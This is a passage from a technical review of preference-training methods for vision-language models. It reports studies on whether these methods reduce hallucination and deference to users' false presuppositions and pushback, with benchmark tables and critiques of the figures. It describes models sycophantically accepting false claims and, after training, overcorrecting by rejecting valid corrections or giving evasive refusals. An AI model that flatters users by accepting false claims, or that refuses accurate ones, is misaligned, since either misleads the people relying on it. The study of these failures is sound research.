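The part $t$ depends only on the text, and $v$ depends on the image as well. DPO compares two answers to the same image, so the difference in reward includes $t(x,y_w)-t(x,y_l)$. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer or more cautious, training can reduce the loss by raising $t$ for such answers without changing $v$.

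In the Bunny experiment, though, the two copies may have scored alike because neither learned much. Ordinary DPO raised the model's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6.

*The Devil Is in the Details* provides stronger evidence, from reward models built on InternVL2-8B. The table shows how often they picked the preferred answer in held-out pairs from the dataset they were trained on. In POVID, the rejected answers are good answers that have had hallucinations inserted.

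| Images | VLFeedback | RLHF-V | POVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1% | 87.0% | 100.0% |
| In training only | 82.5% | 84.3% | 98.8% |
| In neither | 85.4% | 85.5% | 99.5% |

A reward model that was never given images was almost as accurate as one that always was. This is surprising for RLHF-V, whose pairs differ mainly in the corrected passages. The preferred answer was longer in 67.8% of its pairs, but the text-only models remained accurate after the researchers balanced the lengths, so other textual clues must exist. These clues don't carry over well between datasets. Reward models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own dataset and 68.1% on the others. On the other datasets, they were 39.5 points less accurate on pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. DPO trains on the same kind of pairs, so it could teach a model the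 same clues.

### Adding a comparison between images

Wang and colleagues' method, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. The first compares the same answer under two images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I^-,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid I^-,x)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the original image and $I^-$ a damaged version, by default a random crop of less than 20% of it. The answer is the same on both sides, so $t$ cancels and the model can reduce this loss only by responding to the difference between the images. (The rescaling factor $Z(I,x)$ no longer cancels, because it depends on the image, so this term does not follow from the RLHF objective as ordinary DPO does.)

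The other addition is an anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)}-\delta\right)$$

With $\delta=0$, the value they used, it pushes the better answer's probability above its starting level, which makes DPO less likely to lower the probability of both answers. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO loss and these two terms.

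| Training of Bunny | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference stage | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO with anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO with image comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO (both) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

Adding the image comparison alone raised DPO's MMHal-Bench score by 0.22, adding the anchor alone raised it by 0.08, and adding both raised it by 0.68. Wang and colleagues also found that an unrelated image worked less well than a crop as the damaged image, probably because it is too easy to tell apart from the original. With the unrelated image, 40.7% of descriptions contained an invented object.

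The closest measure of deference is Bunny's score on the dozen MMHal-Bench questions with false presuppositions, which averaged 0.83 out of 6 before preference training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. The improvement is large, but there are very few questions and no measure of whether the model accepts true claims. There are some signs that Bunny got worse in other ways. Its score on questions about attributes fell from 3.92 to 3.08, although DPO alone lowered it to 3.25, and its descriptions on AMBER covered 67.4% of the objects in the images, down from 75.6%. The breakdown by question type leaves out the copy trained without images, so we can't tell whether DPO's small gain on false presuppositions depended on seeing the images.

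### Using two real images

A model can satisfy mDPO's image comparison by learning to recognise a damaged image. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by pairing two real images, in their case microscope slides of tumours, for which opposite answers are true. For example, they paired a slide that contained dead tissue with one that didn't, both of the same cancer type and from the same hospital, and asked whether dead tissue was present. Their method, Pair-DPO, raises the reward of each answer on the slide where it is true relative to the slide where it is false.

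To check whether the model used the slides, they measured how much its answer probabilities changed when they swapped one slide for the other. This sensitivity is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 2 if the model goes from being certain of one answer to being certain of another. Training on image pairs alone raised it from 0.072 to 0.190 with Pair-DPO, but lowered it to 0.067 with an mDPO-style method that removed parts of the slide.

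Sensitivity can also rise because a model reacts to something irrelevant, such as the staining. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at pairs where the model's answer changed and counted how often it changed in the right direction, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Pair-DPO reached 64.8%. The mDPO-style method reached 57.7%, with a margin of error that extends down to 50%.

A repeat of the experiment used ordinary photographs and eight vision-language models. The test, NaturalBench, groups two questions with two images and counts a group as correct only if all four answers are right. Supervised training on such image pairs raised this score by 5.1 to 10.0 points, and Pair-DPO added only 0.1 to 4.3 more. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on the same question with different images, which does not require preference training.

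### Using answers that ignore the image or the question

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, addressed the problem by adding two kinds of answers to the RLAIF-V data as the worse answers in preference pairs. To get language-biased answers, they masked the image and had the model answer from the question alone. For example, when asked whether the bear in a picture is white, the model might say that it is brown, although the picture shows a polar bear. To get vision-biased answers, they masked the question, so the model might describe the bear without addressing what the user asked.

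A model that answers blind is sometimes right by luck, as it would be about a brown bear, and training would then penalise a correct answer. To limit the damage, Zhang and colleagues replaced the DPO loss for these pairs with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NaPO}}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability, computed as in DPO, that the better answer beats the worse one. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary DPO loss, $-\log p$. A larger $q$ gives less weight to pairs that the model strongly disagrees with, which are more likely to be mislabelled. The method adjusts $q$ during training.

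They tested the results on VLind-Bench, which scores how well models resist language priors and common-sense assumptions that conflict with the image.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | Language priors, 7B | Invented objects, 7B | Language priors, 13B | Invented objects, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference stage | 0.0 | 53.6% | 20.9 | 53.3% |
| DPO | 25.4 | 32.0% | 21.2 | 25.8% |
| mDPO | 0.4 | 35.3% | 16.9 | 30.3% |
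| Biased answers added | 44.0 | 25.7% | 25.1 | 23.7% |

Ordinary DPO halved the share of the 13B model's descriptions that contained invented objects but hardly changed the model's resistance to language priors. mDPO also greatly reduced invented objects but left the 13B model slightly worse at resisting priors. These are the clearest cases here of a model hallucinating less without relying more on the image. The 7B results are harder to interpret because the model's starting score of exactly zero may reflect a fixed habit, such as always answering "yes", that DPO happened to break.

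The paper says that language-biased answers improved resistance to language priors more than vision-biased ones did, but its figures are inconsistent. The 7B model trained without vision-biased answers scored 36.4. The one trained without language-biased answers scored 31.4 in one table and 41.4 in another. The higher figure would reverse the conclusion.

Language-biased answers could help train models not to defer to false claims. A model will often guess a colour when asked about a cat it cannot see, and that guess is an example of accepting a false presupposition. But the method teaches the model to correct the presupposition only if the better answer in the pair says that there is no cat, and the RLAIF-V prompts were not designed to contain false claims.

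### Evidence that preference training can improve vision

DPO does not always neglect the image. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same models with either SFT or DPO on the same 20,000 prompts. In one comparison, DPO beat SFT by 4.2 points on reading text and charts, by 2.4 points on other questions that depend heavily on vision, and by as little as 0.3 points on questions that depend more on knowledge.

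They then detached the vision encoders and tested them on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. The encoders from the DPO models were up to 2 points more accurate, which a change in answering style cannot explain. The results may differ from those for Bunny because Song and colleagues updated all the model's parameters, including the vision encoder, while Wang and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters.

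Better vision should help a model notice that a user is wrong, but the *PVFH-Bench* results showed that it does not ensure the model will say so.

### When training against images favours text

Preference training can also make a model rely less on images. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on 1,834 preference pairs. Each prompt combined a factual question with a picture of a text passage that gave a false answer. Training favored the true answer over the one in the picture.

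They tested the model on a different dataset, using questions it could answer correctly from memory. Each question came with two misleading passages, one as text and one as a picture, that supported different wrong answers. Let $F_I$ be the share of questions on which the model gave the picture's answer in all three attempts, and $F_T$ the same share for the text's answer. The image-over-text gap is

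$$G=100\times\frac{F_I-F_T}{F_I+F_T}$$

A gap of −100 means the model follows only the text, and +100 means it follows only the picture. With the picture first, the gap was −68.89 before DPO and −88.08 afterwards. With the text first, it went from +68.47 to +65.57. The model usually followed whichever came last, and DPO shifted it towards the text in both orders, but much more when the picture came first.

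In that order, the model gave the text's answer 5.4 times as often as the picture's before training and 15.8 times as often afterwards. The ratio could have risen this much even if the model followed the text no more often than before. For example, if it had followed the text on 70% of questions both before and after training, a fall in picture-following from 12.9% to 4.4% would have produced the same change. Picture-following did fall, from 41.1% to 38.2% on average over both orders.

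We can learn little from the study about training on grounded preference data, because the better answer always contradicted the picture. The passages also weren't claims by the user, and the pictures contained text rather than scenes. But the result shows that training a model not to rely on one source can leave it relying on another that is just as wrong.

SFT worked better in this study. It brought the gap closer to zero in both orders, from −68.97 to −67.07 and from +73.82 to +52.04. When a picture was the only evidence, the model followed misleading pictures less often (83.3%, down from 92.9%) and reliable pictures slightly more often (83.9%, up from 80.4%). However, Lee and colleagues supplemented the SFT data with 786 examples in which an image contradicted a claim, so the difference may be due to the data rather than the training method.

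### How to run the check

The simplest check is to swap the image in the test. Before and after the preference stage, a researcher asks the model "What colour is the cat?" about a picture of a street without a cat and a similar picture with one. The researcher can test suggested answers and pushback the same way, using one picture that makes the user's claim false and another that makes it true.

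| Change after the preference stage | Likely lesson |
|---|---|
| The model accepts the claim less often for both pictures | A manner of answering: contradict the user or avoid committing |
| The model accepts the claim more often for both pictures | A manner of answering: agree with the user |
| The model accepts the claim less often where it is false, and as often where it is true | Looking at the image |

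A blank image is a less useful test when the user's question falsely presupposes something, such as a cat in the picture. "There is no cat" is also correct for a blank image, so a model that checks the image and a model that denies everything would give the same answer. The test works better when the user suggests a wrong answer about a detail, such as the time on a clock. If the model gives the right time as often with a blank image as with the original, it isn't getting the answer from the image.

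Some results will fall between the rows of the table, with acceptance of false claims dropping a lot and acceptance of true ones dropping a little. This can happen even if the model uses the image no better than before. Suppose a model accepts a claim when its evidence for the claim passes a threshold. On the pushback test described earlier, LLaVA-1.5 accepted 98.6% of valid corrections and 94.6% of false ones, a gap of 4 points. If evidence strength follows a bell curve of the same width for valid and false corrections, raising the threshold alone could lower these rates to about 62% and 38%, widening the gap to about 23 points.

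Retraining a copy of the model on the same preference pairs without their images helps to settle such cases. This copy can learn to agree less readily but has little chance of learning to interpret images better. If it improves as much on the swapped-image test as the model trained with images, preference training mainly changed how the model answers. If the model trained with images improves clearly more, preference training taught it to use the image.

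Training a copy of the model without images also changes the input format, which could affect its performance. Another copy, trained with the images shuffled among the pairs, would keep the format but break the link between image and answer. If the model trained on the correct images outperforms both copies over several training runs, input format and chance are unlikely to explain the difference.

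## Before-and-after tests with false presuppositions

LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V and Silkie were all tested on MMHal-Bench, which includes twelve questions about objects that are not in the image, one for each topic, such as animals, food and vehicles. The correct answer is that the object is missing.

Twelve questions can reveal only a very large change. If the preference stage made no real difference, an answer that changed would be as likely to get worse as better. Six answers would then have to improve, with none getting worse, before chance became an unlikely explanation (about 3%, counting changes in either direction). In the Bunny experiment, ordinary DPO raised the average score on these questions from 0.83 to 1.50, a total of 8 points, which could come from just two answers. mDPO raised it from 0.83 to 4.17, a total of 40 points, which requires at least seven answers to improve.

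The original LLaVA is also a poor baseline here because Sun and colleagues chose questions it got wrong, which gives almost any other model an advantage.

### The parked motorcycle

Sun and colleagues warn that evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, and the example they use to show that LLaVA-RLHF hallucinates less is partly evasive. The picture shows a parked motorcycle with nobody on it, and the user asks for the rider's gender. The original LLaVA answered that the rider is a woman, and LLaVA-SFT+ answered that the rider is a man. LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image doesn't give enough information to tell. It said the motorcycle was parked, but added that the rider could be a man, a woman or non-binary, and that gender shouldn't be judged by appearance.

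The model no longer invents a gender, which is an improvement, but it still defers by treating the rider as a real person whose gender is unclear. Its warning about appearance would apply equally to a photograph that clearly shows a rider. The preference stage may have taught the model to look for the rider, to express uncertainty (which the raters' instructions encouraged) or to avoid questions about gender. Asking the same question about a picture with a rider would help distinguish these explanations.

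### MAD-Bench

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) created a much larger test, MAD-Bench, in *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* It has 1,000 deceptive prompts, 778 of which ask about objects that aren't in the image. The others misdescribe the scene (115), written text (51), the number of objects (32) or an object's attributes (24). GPT-4o wrote the questions, people filtered them, and GPT-4o then judged whether each answer went along with the false claim. Its judgments matched human judgments on 98% of 500 answers.

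The scores are for models from 2024 and are now out of date. In the results table, GPT-4V resisted 82.8% of the prompts and GPT-4o 82.4%, though the abstract attributes the higher figure to GPT-4o. Qwen-VL-Chat resisted 74.2%, and the other 16 models resisted between 4% and 50%.

Two of these results bear on Silkie, which was trained from Qwen-VL-Chat using GPT-4V's ratings. On questions about absent objects, GPT-4V resisted 83.2% of false claims, so it probably recognised most corrections as right when it rated them. But Qwen-VL-Chat already resisted 77.5%, so an annotator like GPT-4V could improve it only slightly on such questions.

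None of the 19 models was tested both before and after preference training. One of them, MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5, resisted only 18.7% of the prompts. It belongs to the family whose developers used RLAIF-V's method to reduce hallucination, but without a score for the same model before that training, we can't tell whether the training made it more or less deferential.

Qian and colleagues also tried adding a paragraph to the prompt that told the model to check the question against the image before answering.

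| Model | Prompts resisted | With the added paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5 | 18.7% | 82.3% |
| Phi-3-vision | 28.1% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL, 7B | 46.5% | 60.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13B | 49.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4V | 82.8% | 92.2% |

MiniCPM's jump suggests that it could detect most of the false claims but usually did not reject them. However, MAD-Bench contains no true claims as a control, so the paragraph may also have made models reject users' correct claims.

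### How HalluScope separates deference from misperception

*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative before-and-after test. It introduces a test, HalluScope, and a training method, HalluVL-DPO, both aimed at false presuppositions.

For each photograph, HalluScope uses three objects: one that is present, an absent one chosen at random, and an absent one that would fit the scene. To find the third, Khayatan and colleagues measured how strongly objects tend to appear together, using pointwise mutual information:

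$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of images that contain object $a$, and $P(a,b)$ is the share that contain both $a$ and $b$. If 2% of images contained a baseball cap, 1% a bat and 0.5% both, the PMI of the cap and bat would be $\log 25$, or about 3.2. Objects that appear together only as often as chance predicts have a PMI of zero. The researchers summed each candidate's positive PMI values with all the objects in the scene, then chose the highest-scoring candidate that was actually absent from the scene.

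In one baseball scene, the three objects are a bat, a statue and a cap. The model gets a direct question about each ("Does the image contain a baseball cap?") and one question that presupposes the missing cap ("What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"). As in *PVFH-Bench*, comparing the direct and presupposing questions helps rule out misperception.

HalluScope has two sets of about 3,000 images each, which differ in how the researchers found the objects. On the set based on human labels, InternVL3.5-8B, a 2025 model, correctly denied that the plausible object was present in 64.9% of direct questions but rejected only 41.6% of the false presuppositions. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 54.6% and 6.3%. Qwen2-VL-7B did better, at 86.8% and 59.3%, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to decide doubtful cases when labelling objects as present or absent.

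### How HalluVL-DPO builds preference pairs

For training, Khayatan and colleagues generated about 27,000 synthetic images and used a detection model to check which objects appeared in them. They then had the model they wanted to train write answers with the help of hints. If a question is about a cat that isn't in the image, a true hint that there is no cat leads the model to write a correction, which becomes the better answer in a pair. If the cat is in the image, a false hint that it is missing leads the model to write a denial, which becomes the worse answer.

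A highly deferential model rarely produces a correction unaided, which is a problem for methods that compare answers sampled from a single model, such as LLaVA-RLHF and RLAIF-V. The hints solve this problem by eliciting corrections. These corrections are also in the model's own words, which should make them easier to learn through DPO. As with HDPO, a judge's bias toward agreement cannot affect the data. If the model ignores a hint, though, the pair may be wrong or useless for training.

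Each model trained on 20,000 pairs. Of every 30 pairs, 5 have a question with a false presupposition, 10 have a question with a true presupposition, 6 have a direct question about whether an object is present, and 9 have a request for a description. In half of the 10 pairs with a true presupposition, the worse answer denies that the object is present, and in the other half it gets a detail such as the colour wrong.

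A model trained on description pairs can learn to write shorter descriptions instead of better ones. With the basic hint method, Qwen2-VL's better descriptions averaged 95 tokens and its worse ones 185. A model trained only on those pairs shortened its descriptions by more than 70%. Khayatan and colleagues therefore made two thirds of the description pairs with methods that keep the two lengths about equal.

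In a weighted version of the method, GPT-5-mini rates from 1 to 3 how much the two answers in each pair differ in meaning, and higher-rated pairs get more weight in the DPO loss.

### Fewer false presuppositions accepted, and fewer true ones

The table gives the results in percent. The first three numeric columns come from HalluScope and the last two from CP-Bench, which has 750 questions with false presuppositions and 750 with true ones. VCD and Antidote are rival methods.

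| Model | Confirms present object | Denies plausible absent object | Rejects false presupposition | Rejects false presupposition (CP-Bench) | Accepts true presupposition (CP-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 94.9 | 58.5 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 100.0 |
| + VCD | 86.5 | 55.9 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 100.0 |
| + Antidote, original settings | 93.7 | 60.1 | 39.9 | 27.7 | 90.3 |
| + Antidote, tuned settings | 94.9 | 53.9 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 70.5 |
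| + HalluVL-DPO | 87.4 | 76.5 | 83.5 | 71.2 | 75.5 |
| + HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 84.3 | 81.3 | 84.7 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 93.3 | 85.3 | 58.0 | 19.2 | 88.0 |
| + VCD | 93.7 | 80.6 | 58.4 | 23.8 | 88.4 |
| + HalluVL-DPO | 93.4 | 83.3 | 80.4 | 63.4 | 75.3 |
| + HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 92.0 | 84.8 | 82.8 | 75.0 | 69.6 |

On HalluScope, the deference rate fell after preference training from 94% to 16% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 42% to 20% for Qwen2-VL. The models had trained on synthetic images and HalluScope uses photographs, so the improvement was not limited to the kind of image used in training. This is strong evidence that preference training can greatly reduce deference to false presuppositions.

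Some of the reduction was overcorrection. After training, LLaVA-1.5 accepted 75.5% of true presuppositions, down from 100%, and Qwen2-VL accepted 75.3%, down from 88%. Both tests also count evasive answers as rejections. Under CP-Bench's rules, LLaVA-RLHF's reply about the motorcyclist would probably count as a success because the model declined to name a gender.

The models became more reluctant to accept claims, but they also became better at distinguishing true presuppositions from false ones. Qwen2-VL's acceptance of true claims fell from 88% to 75%. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier for LLaVA-1.5, if training had only raised the model's threshold for accepting claims, its deference rate on CP-Bench should have fallen from 81% to about 65%, but it fell to 37%.

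Qwen2-VL rejected 22 percentage points more of the false presuppositions after training, but better vision does not explain the improvement. Its answers to direct questions hardly changed, and it became slightly worse at denying the plausible absent object. It seems to have learned to act on what it could already see. LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, denied absent objects more often when asked directly but also confirmed fewer of the present ones, so part of its improvement came from a greater tendency to answer "no".

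After Antidote training with tuned settings, LLaVA-1.5 rejected 81.8% of false presuppositions but denied the same absent objects in only 53.9% of direct questions. For at least 28% of the images, it therefore rejected the presupposition but did not deny the object when asked directly. This suggests that it learned to reject a certain kind of question instead of checking the image. The same calculation gives at least 7% for HalluVL-DPO.

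A smaller experiment with LLaVA-1.5 shows how the choice of pairs affects overcorrection. Khayatan and colleagues trained one copy on 9,000 pairs whose answers GPT-5-mini had rated 3 (clearly different in meaning) and another on 9,000 pairs rated 2 (moderately different). The first copy rejected 81.1% of false presuppositions, but its recognition of present objects fell from 94.9% to 74.7%. The second rejected 64.0% of false presuppositions and recognised 88.4% of present objects. Khayatan and colleagues explain that the better answer was more often a denial in the pairs rated 3. Training can therefore teach a model to say "no" too often even when every pair is accurate.

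Some of the pairs rated 2 may well have contained corrections of false claims. A 2 meant that both answers mentioned the same objects, and "There is no cat" and "The cat is grey" both mention a cat. These pairs therefore don't show that a model can learn to reject false claims without seeing any corrections.

### Whether ordinary grounded data would do the same

HalluVL-DPO's results come from data designed to contain false presuppositions, but most preference data for reducing hallucination aren't designed that way. The other methods in the table don't show whether ordinary preference data would also work. VCD barely changed deference to false presuppositions, but it involves no training. It compares the model's outputs for the original image and a noisy copy. Antidote uses DPO, but a quarter of its pairs contain false presuppositions, so it also targets them.

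An ablation by Khayatan and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. They removed one type of question pair at a time while keeping the total number of pairs the same. Removing a type lowered scores mostly on tests with the same kind of question, which suggests that learning to answer direct questions about objects does little to help models handle false presuppositions. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found that HA-DPO reduced ordinary hallucinations but not those induced by false text.

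However, removing the pairs in which the worse answer got a detail wrong lowered scores on every test. Those pairs contain no false presuppositions, so ordinary grounded data may help a little, at least alongside targeted data.

Training settings can matter as much as the choice of data. Khayatan and colleagues had to rebuild Antidote's dataset because the original was not public. After training on the same mix of data, LLaVA-1.5 rejected 39.9% of HalluScope's false presuppositions with the original paper's settings and 81.8% with settings they found through their own search. If a study finds that preference training leaves deference unchanged, its settings may therefore be the reason. The search favoured settings that did well on hallucination tests, so the highest scores may be somewhat optimistic.

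With HalluVL-DPO, LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet, which tests general ability across varied visual tasks, fell from 38 to 34.5, while Qwen2-VL's rose from 64.6 to 65.7.

### Declining to answer when the image is not enough

HalluVL-DPO's evaluation doesn't include a model trained only to imitate the better answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), so it is unclear whether the model also needed to learn from comparisons with worse answers. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with preference training on a broader task. They trained three vision-language models with 10,000 examples and tested them on 900 questions that can't be answered from the image. Only 188 of these questions have false premises, while 222 depend on missing context, 305 are subjective or philosophical, and 185 are too vague.

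Besides SFT and DPO, they used the preference methods ORPO, which combines imitation of the better answer with a preference term, and SimPO, a version of DPO without a reference model. The table gives the percentage of questions each model declined to answer. The figure in brackets is the percentage of responses that contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
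|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 (1.8) | 87.7 (27.9) | 40.4 (2.1) | 83.9 (33.2) | 20.0 (2.8) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 (1.6) | 90.3 (17.1) | 31.1 (1.0) | 87.3 (13.4) | 27.7 (1.7) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 (2.4) | 94.9 (17.7) | 88.7 (24.1) | 94.2 (22.3) | 38.9 (2.6) |

SFT raised refusals the most in every model, and ORPO, which includes an imitation term, came close. DPO made a large difference only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and SimPO had little effect on any model. This fits Yang and colleagues' argument that DPO struggles to teach answers a model almost never gave before training, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B already declined the most questions.

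Much of the increase was not clean. Up to a third of responses mixed refusing with answering, much as LLaVA-RLHF did with the motorcyclist.

It's also unclear how well these figures measure deference, because false-premise questions make up only a fifth of the test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 71.3% of them before training. Even if it declined all of them after SFT, they would account for only 6 points of its 60-point increase, so most of the increase must have come from questions in which the user claimed nothing false.

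As a control, Suresh and colleagues asked each of the twelve trained models to explain what was in 176 images, and none ever refused. This rules out a habit of refusing everything, but the request presupposes nothing about the image, so a model that had learned to deny whatever a question mentions would still pass. A better control would be a question with a true presupposition, such as "What colour is the car?" asked about a picture with a car.

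Prompt wording also changed how the untrained models behaved. Suresh and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse if the image did not provide enough evidence. It declined 88.3% of the false-premise questions when this instruction came before the question and 95.2% when it came after. Because prompting alone can make such a model decline, a before-and-after comparison has to use exactly the same prompt both times, including any hidden instructions that a developer adds.

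### Rewarding both rejection and acceptance

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions with both true and false premises. A vision-language model picked a fact about an image, such as the number of people in it, and wrote a short caption that mentioned the fact. A language model then wrote a question that assumed either the fact or a false replacement. The dataset covers 13 kinds of premise, including objects, colours, emotions and common sense.

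Training began with SFT, followed by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question and gives answer $i$ the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The reward depends on the answer's format, on whether it is correct, and on another language model's rating of the reasoning. Answers that do better than the group average become more likely. If every answer accepts the false premise and earns the same reward, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Deferential models cause the same difficulty here as with preference pairs, and SFT beforehand can again ease it.

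Li and colleagues report the model's overall accuracy, along with the shares of its rejections and of its acceptances that were right. We can calculate the deference rate from these figures. If the original model rejects a share $a$ of all premises, then $0.840a+0.709(1-a)=0.759$, so $a$ is about 0.38. The model accepts the other 62%, and 29.1% of those are false, so it accepts a false premise in about 18% of all questions. The same figures imply that half of all questions have false premises, so the deference rate is about 18% out of 50%, or 36%.

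| Model | Accuracy | Rejections that were right | Acceptances that were right | Deference rate (calculated) | True-claim acceptance (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 84.0% | 70.9% | 36% | 88% |
| After SFT and GRPO | 79.5% | 86.2% | 74.9% | 30% | 89% |

Deference fell much less than with HalluVL-DPO, but acceptance of true claims did not fall. This may be because rewarding correct answers about both true and false premises gives the model no reason to reject every premise. However, the HalluVL-DPO pairs also included true presuppositions, and acceptance of true claims still fell with that method.

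These results provide little evidence about human feedback, because the reward came mainly from known answers rather than people's preferences. Li and colleagues also compare only the original and the finished model, so SFT alone could have produced the whole improvement. Because the same automatic process generated the training and test questions, the model may have learned to recognise patterns in how that process generates false premises.

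## Before-and-after tests with user pushback

HalluVL-DPO and the other methods in the previous section trained models to reject a false claim in their first reply, but pushback comes after that reply. Suppose a model correctly says that there is no cat in the street, and the user answers, "I don't think that's right." The model must now either keep its answer or change it, and training on single replies includes no examples of this choice.

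Giving in can be reasonable, because an objection is evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and users object to 10% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer was correct is only 0.09/(0.09 + 0.08), or about 53%, so the model should look again. If the model instead answers 99% correctly, the chance is about 93%, and it should usually stand by its answer. To handle pushback well, a model therefore needs some sense of how reliable its reading of the image is.

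A model can resist one form of false claim but not another. Pi and colleagues tested models from 2024 on yes/no questions, with a maximum score of 2,200. InternVL2-8B scored 1,664 when the user gave no opinion, 1,349 when the user hesitantly suggested the wrong answer, and 703 when the user objected to a correct answer. LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B scored 1,489 when the user gave no opinion, but its score fell further after the hesitant suggestion (704) than after the objection (1,257).

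In text-only models, some resistance to pressure carries over to suggested answers. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, rewarded models for keeping correct answers under pressure, among other things. The models then deferred less to answers suggested in advance, by up to 17 percentage points, although the training included no such prompts. It remains an open question whether resistance to false presuppositions carries over to pushback in models that see images.

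### How MM-SY measures pushback

MM-SY, the pushback test mentioned earlier, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Li and colleagues took 150 simple questions from each of ten categories, including colours, counts, positions, sports and whether an object is present. The model chooses one of four options. If it is right, the user tells it to switch to a particular wrong option. Otherwise, the user tells it the right option, to measure true-claim acceptance.

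The user objects in a suggestive, polite or forceful tone, and the effect of tone varies by model. LLaVA-1.5 gave in to 99.4% of suggestive objections and 89.7% of forceful ones, while GPT-4V gave in to 30.9% of suggestive objections and 56.8% of forceful ones. Repeating the objection up to five times raised the deference rate by less than 5 percentage points in the three models tested. Islam and colleagues cite text-only work in which models conformed more under continued pressure, but LLaVA-1.5's deference rate was already so high that it could hardly increase.

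### Prompting, SFT and DPO on MM-SY

Li and colleagues then tried to reduce deference with a prompt, SFT and DPO. In the prompt, they told the model that it is very confident and has the courage to stand up for what is right. For SFT, they replaced 1,000 of the 665,000 examples in LLaVA-1.5's original training data with synthetic conversations. For DPO, they used 10,000 synthetic examples. They designed both kinds of training to teach the model to reject false corrections and accept valid ones, with equal weight on the two goals.

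The table gives the results in percent. In the last column, the user says that a wrong answer is wrong without naming the right one.

| Model | First answer correct | Deference rate | Accepts valid correction | Finds right answer unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 84.7 | 94.6 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| + prompt | 84.7 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 8.7 |
| + SFT | 88.1 | 25.4 | 42.1 | 24.6 |
| + DPO | 84.3 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
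| InternVL-1.5, 26B | 93.2 | 90.6 | 98.6 | 33.0 |
| + prompt | 93.1 | 77.7 | 94.7 | 25.5 |
| + SFT | 92.1 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| + DPO | 93.7 | 13.2 | 29.7 | 35.2 |

DPO nearly eliminated LLaVA-1.5's deference, but the model also almost stopped accepting valid corrections. It accepted a smaller share of valid corrections than of false ones. InternVL-1.5's acceptance of corrections fell by a smaller proportion, but still by over two thirds. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier, none of the six altered versions was better than its starting model at telling valid corrections from false ones.

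The training data may explain part of this. In the sample DPO templates that Li and colleagues print, the preferred answer always keeps the original choice and the rejected answer always switches to the user's. A model can learn to favor the preferred answer by learning a phrase, without using the image. The training was also meant to include valid user corrections, where the preferred answer is to switch, but the results suggest that LLaVA-1.5 learned little from them.

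Li and colleagues added the last column to separate helpfulness from deference, reasoning that a helpful model can find the right answer when told it is wrong, while a deferential one needs the user to supply it. They conclude that DPO preserved or slightly improved InternVL-1.5's helpfulness. But its scores of 33.0% and 35.2% are about what a model would get by dropping its wrong first answer and guessing among the other three options. LLaVA-1.5 scored far lower, at 3.0%, probably because it mostly repeated its first answer when the user named no alternative.

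The control also rests on much less data than the deference rate because it uses only questions that the model got wrong, about 230 of the 1,500 for LLaVA-1.5 and about 100 for InternVL-1.5. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The detailed results for LLaVA-1.5 after SFT average about 18% deference, while the main table lists 25.4%. The fall in deference is too large for this discrepancy to change its direction.

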